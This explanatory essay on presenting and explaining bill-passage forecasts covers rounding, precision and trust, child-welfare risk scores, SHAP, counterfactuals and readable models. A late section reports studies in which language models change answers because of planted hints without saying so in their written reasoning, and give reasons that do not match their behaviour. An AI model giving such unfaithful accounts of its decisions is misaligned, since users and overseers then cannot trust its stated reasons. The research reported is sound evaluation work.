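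Friedman and colleagues wanted to know how much accuracy intelligence agencies lose by expressing forecasts in words instead of percentages. US guidelines for analysts divide the scale from 0 to 100% into seven verbal categories, such as "unlikely" and "very likely". Levels of confidence (low, moderate and high) in effect divide it into three, and phrases such as "we judge" into two. The researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category and measured how much worse the Brier scores became.

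| Forecasters | Average loss with seven equal steps | Three steps | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their losses look enormous partly because their errors were small to begin with. If one of them gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding to two steps turns the 2% into 25% and raises the score to 0.0625, more than 150 times as high. A few questions with nearly perfect forecasts can therefore greatly raise the average loss. Superforecasters' losses were still large on the median question, at 10.2% with seven steps and 141.7% with two.

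The losses also depended on where a forecast lay on the scale. With seven steps, superforecasters lost an average of 85.8% on forecasts between 0 and 14%, but only 1.8% on forecasts close to 50%. Most bills in Congress belong in that lowest step. But when Friedman and colleagues analyzed all forecasters together, rounding the lowest forecasts improved accuracy on the median question by 0.5%. A likely reason is overconfidence, since someone who says 1% too readily does better if the 1% is rounded to 7%. Fine distinctions near zero can therefore reduce accuracy unless the forecaster is able to make them reliably.

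Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of equal steps that caused no detectable loss. For the average superforecaster it was about 11, roughly as fine as rounding to the nearest ten. This is weak evidence for the tracking site's rounding, because the test can miss small losses in one person's forecasts and equal steps don't suit a task where precision matters far more near 0 than near 50%.

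Among forecasters of similar overall skill, the ability to make fine distinctions did not depend on education or skill with numbers. It was greater among people whom the organizers randomly assigned to an hour of training or to a team. People made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, but a bill's outcome can take almost two years.

### How many digits a model can justify

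The 11 steps of skilled human forecasters can't be carried over to a bill-tracking site whose scores come from a model. The model may distinguish bills more finely than any person could, or its decimals may be meaningless. The vendor can find out by repeating the tournament analysis on its own archive, rounding the old scores to the nearest one, five and ten points and comparing the Brier scores with those of the unrounded scores.

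Outsiders can also estimate how many bills it would take to show that two neighboring scores mean different things. Suppose the site has given one group of n bills a score of p and another group of n bills a score of q. If the scores are calibrated, the groups' passage rates should differ by about p − q. A rough minimum test is that this difference should be at least twice its standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. That requires:

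n = 4[p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

| Scores to tell apart | Finished bills needed at each score |
|---|---|
| 12% and 6% | 180 |
| 2% and 1% | 1,200 |
| 0.8% and 0.4% | 3,000 |
| 13% and 12% | 8,700 |
| 12.1% and 12.0% | 850,000 |

The last figure is about twelve times the number of bills in Nay's whole test, which covered seven Congresses. No vendor could show from federal bills that the decimal in 12.1% means anything, and dropping it loses almost nothing. But a vendor with a few years of data could show that 12% differs from 6%, and one with a larger archive could show that 2% differs from 1%. Vendors would actually need somewhat more bills than the formula gives, because it treats bills as independent, and companion bills in the two chambers often have the same outcome.

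A sensible display would therefore use whole percentages for most scores and finer steps only below 1%, if the archive supports them.

### Why extra digits look expert

When people give estimates, precision is a reasonable sign of knowledge. Someone who says a town is 212 miles away, rather than 200, has probably looked it up. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's more precise estimates tended to be more accurate and were made with more confidence. The number of significant figures also gave information about accuracy that people's stated confidence did not.

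Listeners rely on precision as a cue even when they have no other evidence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer. In one, volunteers read other people's supposed answers to geography questions and thought an answer such as 20.85 miles showed more confidence than 21 miles. In the other, they played a game based on *The Price Is Right* and chose advisers from the audience, preferring people who had suggested prices like $63 to those who had suggested prices like $60. Precision was not evidence of expertise in these experiments, so people could look more expert just by giving more precise numbers.

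This advantage does not grow with every added digit. *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking* (Schultze, 2020) tested on 195 people whether they would follow advice more as it became more precise, or whether very precise advice would backfire, as some research on price negotiations had suggested. Advice taking rose with precision and never reliably fell, but some increases in precision made no difference. People also followed advice more when they thought it was of higher quality. This perception statistically accounted for the effect of precision, but Schultze did not manipulate it and so could not show that it was the cause. Excess digits may therefore stop adding to a vendor's credibility but are unlikely to reduce it, so readers' reactions won't deter a site from printing 12.37%.

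These experiments all concern advice from people, but a score comes from a computer. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, tested whether that matters. They asked 112 people online to estimate what shops pay for a DVD drive on sale for either $30 or $29.75. When a retailer gave the price, people put the shop's cost $8.20 below the round price but only $4.70 below the precise one, so the precise price had more influence on their estimates. When a computer program appeared to calculate the price as an average across three shops, the gap was $7.60 for the round price and $8.10 for the precise one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

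Zhang and Schwarz explain this by the rules of conversation. Listeners expect a speaker to give as much detail as is useful, so they treat the cents as informative, but they don't expect a program to choose its digits for their benefit. In another experiment, even precise numbers from people had no reliable effect when the precision was irrelevant to the task. Participants read that the basketball player ranked fifth in the league made either 50% or 50.2% of his shots. The extra digit raised their estimates for the player ranked eighth from 41.0% to 47.3%, but made no reliable difference for the player ranked 108th.

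The result about computers may not hold for forecasts, but if it does, a decimal on a bill page adds little credibility. An average of three prices naturally comes out in odd cents, while a decimal in a forecast may look like a claim about how good the analysis is. Vendors also sell forecasts under their own names and advertise the number of factors behind them, so readers may well see a forecast as a company's claim rather than a program's calculation. An experiment with 112 people can't settle whether the result applies to forecasts.

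People also remember round numbers better than precise ones. Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022), in *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, gave 1,300 people news stories with either precise figures, such as 41,282 applicants, or rounded ones, such as 40,000. They counted an answer as right if it was within 10% of the precise figure, even for people who had only seen the rounded one. Those who read the round numbers were over 20 percentage points more likely to be right.

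This supports dropping the decimals from 12.37%, but not rounding 6% to 10%. Nguyen and colleagues chose figures that changed by less than 10% when rounded. Rounding 6% to 10% increases the score by two thirds, so a reader who remembers the rounded score perfectly will still be badly wrong about the original.

### Words, numbers and forecasts that prove wrong

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%. As Friedman and colleagues recount, their written report to President Kennedy gave the plan "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report later claimed he had expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favorable.

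*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found that national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. Many analysts still prefer words because they expect nearly the opposite, that a number gives a false impression of rigor and may make decision makers reckless. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers increased their overconfidence, especially among those who performed poorly.

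The choice between words and numbers also affects a forecaster's reputation, and the effect depends on the outcome. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, asked people to imagine consulting a financial adviser about a stock. In the first experiment, with 258 people, the adviser described a substantial rise as "unlikely", "likely", "about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance". Participants then read that they had acted on the forecast and become richer or poorer as a result. They rated the forecast's accuracy, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved and how far they would trust the adviser in future, and Collins and Mandel combined these ratings into a measure of credibility.

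When a low forecast proved wrong because the stock rose, the adviser who had said "20%" kept more credibility than the one who had said "unlikely", by 0.96 standard deviations. When the low forecast proved right, the adviser who had said "unlikely" earned more credibility, by 0.80 standard deviations. For high forecasts, the format made no detectable difference. A second experiment, with 601 people and forecasts of 25% and 75%, gave the same pattern, with differences of 0.80 and 0.46 standard deviations for low forecasts.

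Collins and Mandel attribute this to the advice people read into a forecast. "Unlikely to rise" sounds like a recommendation not to buy. "A 20% chance of rising" is ambiguous because it draws attention to a possible rise, and 20% may even seem like good odds for a stock. Clear advice gets more credit when it turns out well and more blame when it turns out badly. "Likely" and "75%" both sound like recommendations to buy, which would explain why they had the same effect.

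The second experiment supports this account. Collins and Mandel calculated how far each forecast was from the outcome. This distance had almost no relationship with credibility once they controlled for how clearly the forecast implied a recommendation and whether that recommendation turned out well. People judged a forecast more by the advice they thought it gave than by its probability.

Participants also disagreed widely about what the words meant. On average, they matched "unlikely" to 48%. Some may have been stating the chance that the stock would not rise, which would be another reason for a site to avoid the word.

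A bill-tracking company could still have a commercial reason to write "unlikely" instead of "12%", even though the word tells readers less. Of 100 bills with a 12% chance of passing, about 88 will fail. If readers react as participants did to the imaginary stock adviser, "unlikely" will earn the company more credibility than the number on those 88 bills and less on the 12 that pass. The overall gain in credibility may not last, because participants judged a single forecast and a lobbyist sees hundreds. In InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, Oppenheimer warns financial advisers, based on research in legal psychology, that people become more skeptical of someone who has been confidently wrong.

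### Scores from 1 to 20 in a child-welfare office

Officials in Douglas County, Colorado, use scores to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see a score after their initial discussion. The scoring model used 460 variables from past records to predict whether a court or agency would remove the child from home within two years.

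The screen showed a score from 1 to 20 on a dial, beside the percentage of children with that score who were expected to be removed. The score was a rank, with each step covering a twentieth of the scale's cases, but it was easy to mistake for a measure of how large the risk was. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, while those with a score of 20 had a 35% chance.

The caseworkers talked about the score and never about the percentage. They paid attention to very high and very low scores but found the middle ones frustrating. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." Another team, unsure whether a complicated report justified an investigation, thought its score of 8 matched their uncertainty. But an 8 meant that the chance of removal was below 5%, not that the result was uncertain, and the same screen showed this nearby.

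When a score contradicted their judgment, caseworkers usually attributed the difference to the model's weaknesses. They thought it relied too heavily on a family's history, gave too much weight to factors such as alcohol, and lacked context. They correctly believed that it ignored the current report, so a new injury could not raise the score, but they also mistakenly assumed that it counted parents' criminal records. Their three-hour training had not covered the technical details.

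Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In both, the team had planned not to investigate and reconsidered after seeing a high score, 16 in one case and 20 in the other. Across the reports, they found no statistical association between the scores and the decisions to investigate.

Caseworkers can reasonably ignore a middling score, because they have to decide yes or no and a score that would not change their answer doesn't help. The model also predicted removal within two years, while the team had to decide whether the current report called for a visit. Still, a tool can help most in close cases, and the display made a low risk look like an even chance. The study covers one county soon after it introduced the tool, and people may behave differently when they know researchers are recording them.

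A larger trial elsewhere found real effects, but again mostly at one end of the scale. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports on 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, but changed little for children at lower risk. Access to the scores also reduced later reports of maltreatment. A score can therefore do some good even if people attend mainly to the extremes, but a display that leads them to misjudge which scores are extreme is a problem.

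### What a display should show

On Thursday, the librarian's site could show something like this, with invented figures:

- Chance of becoming law: 6%, down from 12% on Monday.
- About 4% of all bills in Congress become law.
- This model has scored 400 finished bills between 5% and 7%. Of these, 25 became law.

The first line uses whole percentages and keeps the earlier score visible. The vendor's archive can support that precision at this end of the scale. The site should calculate changes from the unrounded scores, so that a move from 14.9% to 15.1% appears as no real change. A bill at 0.3% should appear as "less than 1%", not 0%.

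The second line gives the base rate, so the librarian can see that 6% is still above average. Once a bill has cleared a committee, the useful comparison is with other bills that have also cleared one.

The third line is the track record for scores like this one. Of 400 such bills, 6.25% passed, which is close to the forecast, though chance alone could easily shift that rate by two percentage points. A single accuracy figure for the whole site would not show how reliable these scores are when nearly all bills fail. After a model update, the vendor would have to rescore old bills with the new model, excluding any used to train it.

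Vendors may be able to admit uncertainty without putting readers off. In 12 studies with 17,615 people, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) gave participants numerical advice with or without a confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true value. In 11 of the studies, people who saw the interval chose the adviser's forecast over their own more often than those who did not, though the difference was not always statistically significant. A bill score differs slightly, because 6% already expresses uncertainty about the outcome. A range such as 4% to 8% would express uncertainty about the model, which readers might find harder to follow.

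The caseworkers' screen showed a percentage beside every score, but they ignored it and used the dial. An agency would do better to make the percentage the main number or drop the 1-to-20 scale. It would also have more trouble compiling an honest track record than a bill-tracking site would. The site's forecasts probably have little effect on what Congress does, but a high score may lead a caseworker to start the investigation that ends in a child's removal, which then counts as a correct prediction.

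## What an explanation of a score can contain

A track record helps the librarian decide how far to rely on a 6% score, but it doesn't explain why the bill got 6%. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) describes a bank of more than 50 questions that users ask about AI systems, which researchers compiled by interviewing 20 designers. They include questions about how a system works, why it gave a particular result, how well it performs, what data it was trained on and what people can do with its output.

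For the Library Broadband Bill, six questions matter most, and each calls for a different kind of explanation.

| Question | Kind of explanation | What the librarian might read |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly does the software compute? | Published code or data | The program, its learned weights and the past bills behind them |
| How does the system work in general? | Process explanation | "The model compares each bill with bills from earlier Congresses." |
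| Why did this bill get 12%? | List of factors | "Sponsor chairs the committee: +5 points. Hearing held: +3 points." |
| What would have changed the score? | Counterfactual | "Without the hearing, the score would have been 8%." |
| How often are scores like this right? | Track record | "Of 400 bills scored between 5% and 7%, 25 became law." |
| Why was it 12% on Monday and 6% on Thursday? | Account of the change | "The sponsor no longer chairs the committee. The model is the same." |

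How much published code explains depends on what is published with it. Training code alone shows how the vendor built the model, but not which weights the model learned. To reproduce Thursday's 6%, an expert would need the version of the trained model that ran that day and the data the site held about the bill. The expert could then work out most of the other explanations by experiment, but the librarian would have to wait for someone to do so.

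A process explanation is much easier to read, but it is the same for every bill, so it can't show why one bill's score fell. Outcome explanations, such as counterfactuals and lists of factors, can show this because they account for the score of a single case. People also need the two kinds at different times. A designer interviewed for *Questioning the AI* (2020), the study behind the question bank, distinguished "static explanations", which users want when they start using a system, from those they need day to day.

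### Dividing a score among its factors

Suppose that on Monday the bill's sponsor chairs the committee responsible for it, and the committee has held a hearing. The site's model would score the bill as follows with and without these two advantages.

| | No hearing | Hearing held |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor does not chair the committee | 4% | 6% |
| Sponsor chairs the committee | 8% | 12% |

Together the two factors add eight points to the starting 4%, but each factor's share depends on which is counted first. If the chair is counted first, it raises the score from 4% to 8% and the hearing then raises it to 12%, so each adds four points. If the hearing is counted first, it raises the score from 4% to 6% and the chair then raises it to 12%, so the hearing adds two points and the chair six.

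The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a payout among players, averages over all the possible orders:

chair = (4 + 6) / 2 = 5 points

hearing = (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 points

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) proposed SHAP, a widely used set of methods that estimate these values for predictive models. The Shapley value is appealing because it is the only division that meets four conditions, which *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) sets out. The contributions add up to the whole amount (here 5 + 3 = 8). Two factors that behave identically get equal credit. A factor that never makes a difference gets no credit. If a score is the sum of two models' outputs, each factor's credit is the sum of its credits in the two models.

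An exact calculation needs the model's score for every combination of factors. Two factors have four combinations, but 20 have about a million, and the 250 that Westlaw's supplier advertises would have more than 10⁷⁵. Software therefore estimates the values from a sample of combinations. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) used only four orders of 21 factors and five typical cases for comparison, and still needed about 440 model runs to explain one loan prediction.

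Even exact values are easy to misread. The chair accounts for five points, but the score would fall by six, from 12% to 6%, if the sponsor lost the post, because the chair adds more to a bill that has had a hearing. The librarian might expect it to fall by only five. *IDP-PGFE* (2022), a paper on predicting disruptions in fusion experiments, warns against this misreading.

The values also depend on what the software compares the bill with. The 4% starting point is for a bill with neither advantage. If the comparison bill has had a hearing but its sponsor is not the chair, the same 12% breaks down into a starting 6%, six points for the chair and none for the hearing, which is also correct. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that methods also differ in how they remove a factor. Some retrain the model without it, some average over the values it might have had, and some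 substitute a value from a comparison case.

*The Explanation Game* (2019) uses a simple model to show that averaging can give credit to a factor the model doesn't use. Suppose a model looks only at the sponsor's party and gives 10% to majority-party bills and 2% to the rest. If half of all bills come from each party, the average score is 6%. All committee chairs belong to the majority, so the average for bills sponsored by chairs is 10%. When a chair's bill is explained, whichever factor is considered first, party or being a chair, gets credit for the whole four-point rise. Averaged over both orders, being a chair gets two points, although the model would give any other majority-party sponsor the same score.

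Substituting values from a comparison case avoids this problem, but it can require the model to score a bill that could not exist, such as one from a committee chair in the minority party. A list of factors should therefore include the comparison it is based on, and readers should not take the list as a complete record of what the model used.

### Explaining a change in the score

On Thursday the score is 6%. If the sponsor has lost the chair, the list of factors reads "starting point 4%, hearing +2". Suppose instead that the sponsor is still the chair, but the vendor has released a model that no longer uses that factor. The new model gives 4% to bills without a hearing and 6% to bills with one, so its list for the Library Broadband Bill also reads "starting point 4%, hearing +2".

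Comparing Thursday's list with Monday's doesn't help, because in both cases the chair has lost five points and the hearing one.

Hatherley calls "Why 12% then and 6% now?" a bi-factual question because it compares two results that both occurred, whereas a counterfactual question compares the actual result with one that did not occur. *Delta-Audit* (2025) compares the lists of factors that the old and new models produce for the same case to isolate the effect of an update.

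With Monday's facts, the old model gives five points to the chair and three to the hearing, while the new one gives zero and two. Because the facts are the same, the difference must come from the update. If the model had stayed the same and the sponsor had lost the chair, the comparison would have shown no difference. The comparison doesn't show why the new model no longer uses the chair, and it depends on the choice of starting point, as any Shapley calculation does. For the librarian, a line with the dates of the last model update and the last change to the bill's data would often be enough.

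### What would have changed the score

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining decisions without describing the model's inner workings. In their example, a bank tells a loan applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000. A counterfactual explanation of a score gives the values of certain inputs and different values that would have changed the score, with everything else the same.

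To find one, software searches for a new set of inputs, x′, that makes this total as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − target)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the new inputs, and d is their distance from the real inputs, x. The first term penalises missing the target score, and the second penalises large changes to the inputs. The software raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by dividing the size of each change by how much that input typically varies, then adding the results. This tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few inputs.

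Wachter and colleagues tried counterfactual searches on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, admission test scores and race. The network had 941 weights, far too many to read. They searched for changes to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. The first search returned impossible values for race, such as 0.3, although the data used only 0 for white and 1 for Black. After they restricted race to those two values, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. They stress that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because there may be other ways to change the score.

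A single counterfactual may be of little use. A claimant can't act on "you would have had a lower fraud score if you were ten years older", but might be able to act on "if your employer's letter had been on file". Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several.

Counterfactuals also show only what would change the score, which may not change the bill's chances. Suppose the sponsor is the chair, the committee hasn't held a hearing, and the site shows the librarian that a hearing would raise the score from 8% to 12%. She might spend weeks lobbying for one. But hearings may predict success largely because chairs hold them for bills they already intend to advance. If the chair grants a hearing as a favor, the score could rise four points while the bill's chances barely change.

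Advice from a counterfactual can also become wrong when the model is retrained. *ReasonX* (2026) simulates retraining by splitting a set of census records in half and building a small decision tree from each half to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. For the same person, one tree set a threshold at a capital gain of 5,119 and the other at 5,095.5. A gain of 5,100 would be above the second threshold but below the first. An agency that tells claimants what would change their score should also tell them how long that will remain true.

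### Matching the score for the wrong reasons

Some explanations are themselves small models. In a technique called distillation, developers train a short decision tree or set of rules to imitate the black box. LIME, a popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of one case, runs the black box on them and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula applies only to cases like that one.

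Fidelity is the share of cases in which such a simplified explanation reproduces the model's output. If a tree with three questions gives the same "will pass" or "will fail" label as the model for 900 of 1,000 bills, its fidelity is 90%. For percentage scores, someone first has to decide how close the two scores must be to count as a match. Fidelity differs from accuracy because an explanation can perfectly reproduce a model that is usually wrong.

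High fidelity can also mean little when one outcome is rare. If the black box labels 960 of 1,000 bills "will fail", the explanation "every bill fails" has a fidelity of 96%. But it gives the wrong label for all 40 bills that the black box labeled likely to pass, and those are probably the ones people most want explained. A vendor should therefore report fidelity separately for each label.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that it isn't enough for 90% of explanations to be right, because a user who can't tell which tenth are wrong has reason to doubt them all. An explanation that matches nearly every score can also give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple formula to approximate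 its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a formula can use race to imitate a model that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations.

An explanation could also make a model that uses race look harmless by reproducing its scores from neighborhood or income instead. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built misleading explanations of this general kind and found that they could manipulate domain experts' trust in a black box. Measuring fidelity on ordinary cases won't expose the problem, because race nearly always changes together with the factors that replace it. An auditor has to separate them, for instance by changing only the recorded race and running the model again.

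### Models simple enough to read

Rudin recommends using models that people can read directly instead of approximating black boxes. An explanation that only approximates a black box is wrong in some cases, and one that reproduced it perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. A readable model avoids this problem because it needs no separate explanation.

One such model predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if any of three rules applies:

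- The defendant is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The defendant has more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list of rules produced false alarms and missed arrests about as often as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS chose the rules by searching for the list with the lowest sum of its error rate on past cases and a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if doing so lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

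Clerks make fewer entry errors with a short model, and judges can more easily see what it leaves out. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries will contain at least one error 73% of the time. A judge reading the three rules can see that they leave out the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Caseworkers in Douglas County made a similar mistake when they assumed that their tool counted parents' criminal records.

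Rudin argues that simpler models do not necessarily predict less well, as is often claimed, when the data is organized in meaningful columns, such as age or number of prior offences. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models improved the predictions more than the choice of algorithm did, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions that could then be corrected.

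Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and long texts pose a similar difficulty for readable models. In Nay's tests, adding the newest text of a bill to the contextual data reduced the Brier score from 0.028 to 0.021. A short list of rules can't easily use the full wording of a bill, so a readable forecast might lose some of that gain. Nay's comparison doesn't measure how much, because both versions combined several complex models.

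A readable model's accuracy figures need checking too. *Anticipatory Governance in Data-Constrained Environments* (Yuwono, Tjondronegoro and colleagues, 2025) uses a linear regression, chosen partly for transparency, to help Pacific island governments plan training in digital finance. The model accounted for 95.9% of the variation in an index of people's skills. However, some of its inputs were components of that index, so a close fit was to be expected and isn't evidence that the model can forecast what training would achieve.

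Liao and Varshney offer a different defence of black boxes. They accept that approximate explanations can be wrong, but argue that they may be enough for some purposes. A simplified rule can give someone a rough idea of what a system will do next, but someone diagnosing a fault needs the real causes. The librarian might be content with a rough list of factors, but a family under investigation because of a score has much more at stake if the list is wrong in their case.

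Rudin suggests requiring any organization that introduces a black box to report how accurate a readable alternative would be. This would show how much accuracy, if any, users gain from a model they can't read. For fraud or child-welfare scores, whose inputs are mostly columns in a database, the agency should have to show that the black box is more accurate. Vendors have a commercial reason to resist, since few customers would pay for three rules they could copy.

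### Reasons that a language model writes

Smith Moses' forecasts for New York combine a readable points table with judgements by GPT-6.1. If GPT-6.1 rates the governor's support for a bill at 4 and someone asks why, it will write a sensible explanation, but that explanation may not describe what produced the 4.

A language model writes by repeatedly calculating which word is likely to come next. When asked to explain a rating, it generates the explanation the same way, so the reasons it gives may not match the calculation that produced the rating. Asking for the reasons before the rating helps somewhat, because the rating can then depend on them. But other parts of the prompt, such as a sponsor's confident press release, can still influence the rating without appearing in the reasons.

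*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured how often a model's written reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed its answer. Young gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models that write out their reasoning before they answer, then repeated the questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favored that answer, and another said that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

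The rate was only 35.5% for the hint about an earlier answer. If a tracking site includes yesterday's rating in today's prompt, the old rating could therefore influence the new one without being mentioned in the reasons.

Users often see only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. In a cruder count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but final answers are also shorter and may leave out much else. The main figure of 69.7% also depends on the method of judging, since a second method gave 82.6%. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found reasoning that did not match the model's behavior even on ordinary test questions with no planted hint.

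AlMarri and colleagues studied a task closer to civic scoring. They had four small language models estimate the probability of bankruptcy, loan repayment or the expiry of a professional licence from a table of facts. They also asked each model whether each factor would raise the probability, lower it or make no difference, and compared the answers with the factor's effect on the predictions, as measured by SHAP. Depending on the model and the wording of the question, the answers matched 25% to 57% of the time on average, while guessing would give 33%. They suspect that the models relied on the factors' names, so that a word like "cash" sounded favorable whatever its effect on the prediction. But the models predicted poorly, and the questions were about factors in general, not the reasons for a particular score.

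Other evidence is more encouraging. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether the reasons a model gives for one case help others predict its answer to a similar case. They collected explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mostly on tables of facts about patients, employees or bank customers. Five other models then predicted the answers with and without the explanations. The measure was the share of prediction errors that the explanations removed:

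(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the explanations have removed 30% of the errors. The measured reductions ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained information about how the models decided. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one dilemma about a car that would kill either four men or four women, GPT-5.2 let the car continue towards the men and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve the car into the men.

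Written reasons may be especially poor at explaining why a score changed. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined 71 pairs of responses in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The reasoning in these pairs was 96% as similar as the reasoning in pairs with matching answers. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer, though some of the others had too few pairs for a reliable result. So if GPT-6.1's rating of the governor's support fell from 11 to 4, the paragraphs explaining the two ratings might look much the same.

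A more reliable approach is to change the prompt and see whether the answer changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated such experiments for about $1 to $2 per investigation. In one, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a short program's output in 26 of 30 attempts. The program called two of its inputs "max" and "min", although it could return numbers higher than "max". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts. They also gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's internal activity, but none helped the agent predict which edits would change the model's behavior.

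Smith Moses could use the same method to check a rating. If the prompt contained the sponsor's press release, running the prompt 30 times with the release and 30 times without it would show whether the release affected the rating, whatever reasons GPT-6.1 gave.

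## Model accuracy, faithful explanations and users' trust

Researchers have varied a model's accuracy and the fidelity of its explanations (how closely they match the model) separately to learn which affects users' trust more. Most of these researchers describe a model's quality by its accuracy, which is easy to misread without a baseline.

### Why 96% accuracy can mean nothing

As Nay noted, a model that predicts failure for every bill in Congress is right about 96% of the time. A vendor that advertises 96% accuracy may be selling that model or a very good one. Suppose that 36 of 1,000 bills become law, and compare two models:

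| | Always predicts failure | Picks out likely laws |
|---|---|---|
| Bills predicted to pass | 0 | 60 |
| Of these, bills that became law | 0 | 30 |
| Laws missed | 36 | 6 |
| Correct predictions out of 1,000 | 964 | 964 |

The second model correctly identifies 30 of the 36 bills that become law. Half of the bills it flags become law, compared with about one in 28 of all bills. Its accuracy is no higher than the first model's because it also wrongly flags 30 bills, which offsets the 30 it gets right.

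An accuracy figure therefore needs a baseline, such as the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. One way to use the baseline is to calculate what share of its errors the model avoids:

(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

FiscalNote's models of state bills were right 86% of the time against a baseline of 68%, so they avoided about 56% of the baseline's errors. To avoid the same share of errors on bills in Congress, a model would have to be right 98.4% of the time. A model that was right 90% of the time on those bills would make nearly three times as many errors as one that always predicted failure.

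Both models in the table score zero even on this measure. To show the second model's value, a vendor would have to report how many of the enacted bills the model identified and how often its picks became law.

### Offensive tweets and highlighted words

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked people online to imagine moderating a company's social media pages. The analysis covered 286 people, who each marked 15 tweets as offensive or not, then marked 15 tweets described as "very similar" with the help of an automatic system. These were actually the same tweets, so the researchers could see when the system changed someone's mind. Half of the tweets were offensive, so the baseline accuracy is 50%.

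Papenmeier and colleagues gave each participant one of three systems for detecting offensive tweets, which were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. They trained the worst system on reversed labels, so it called nearly every offensive tweet harmless and vice versa.

Each explanation consisted of four colored words in the tweet. These were the words that had most influenced the system in the faithful version, and randomly chosen words in the nonsensical version. To check the difference, the researchers gave each system only the four colored words. The system gave the same label as for the whole tweet at least 97% of the time with the faithful words, compared with 72% to 77% of the time with the random words.

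Participants then answered 19 questions about their trust in the system. The table shows their average scores, with higher numbers meaning more trust.

| Explanation | System right 97% of the time | Right 76% | Right 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Faithful | 2.7 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Nonsensical | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

A nonsensical explanation can lower users' trust as much as a large, realistic loss of accuracy. In the study by Papenmeier and colleagues, trust without an explanation was 0.4 points lower for the 76% accurate system than for the 97% accurate one, and adding random words as an explanation to the 76% system lowered trust by another 0.4 points. Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more than explanation, and across all their systems it does, since trust falls by a full point between the best and the worst. But much of that fall comes from a system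 too inaccurate for any vendor to sell.

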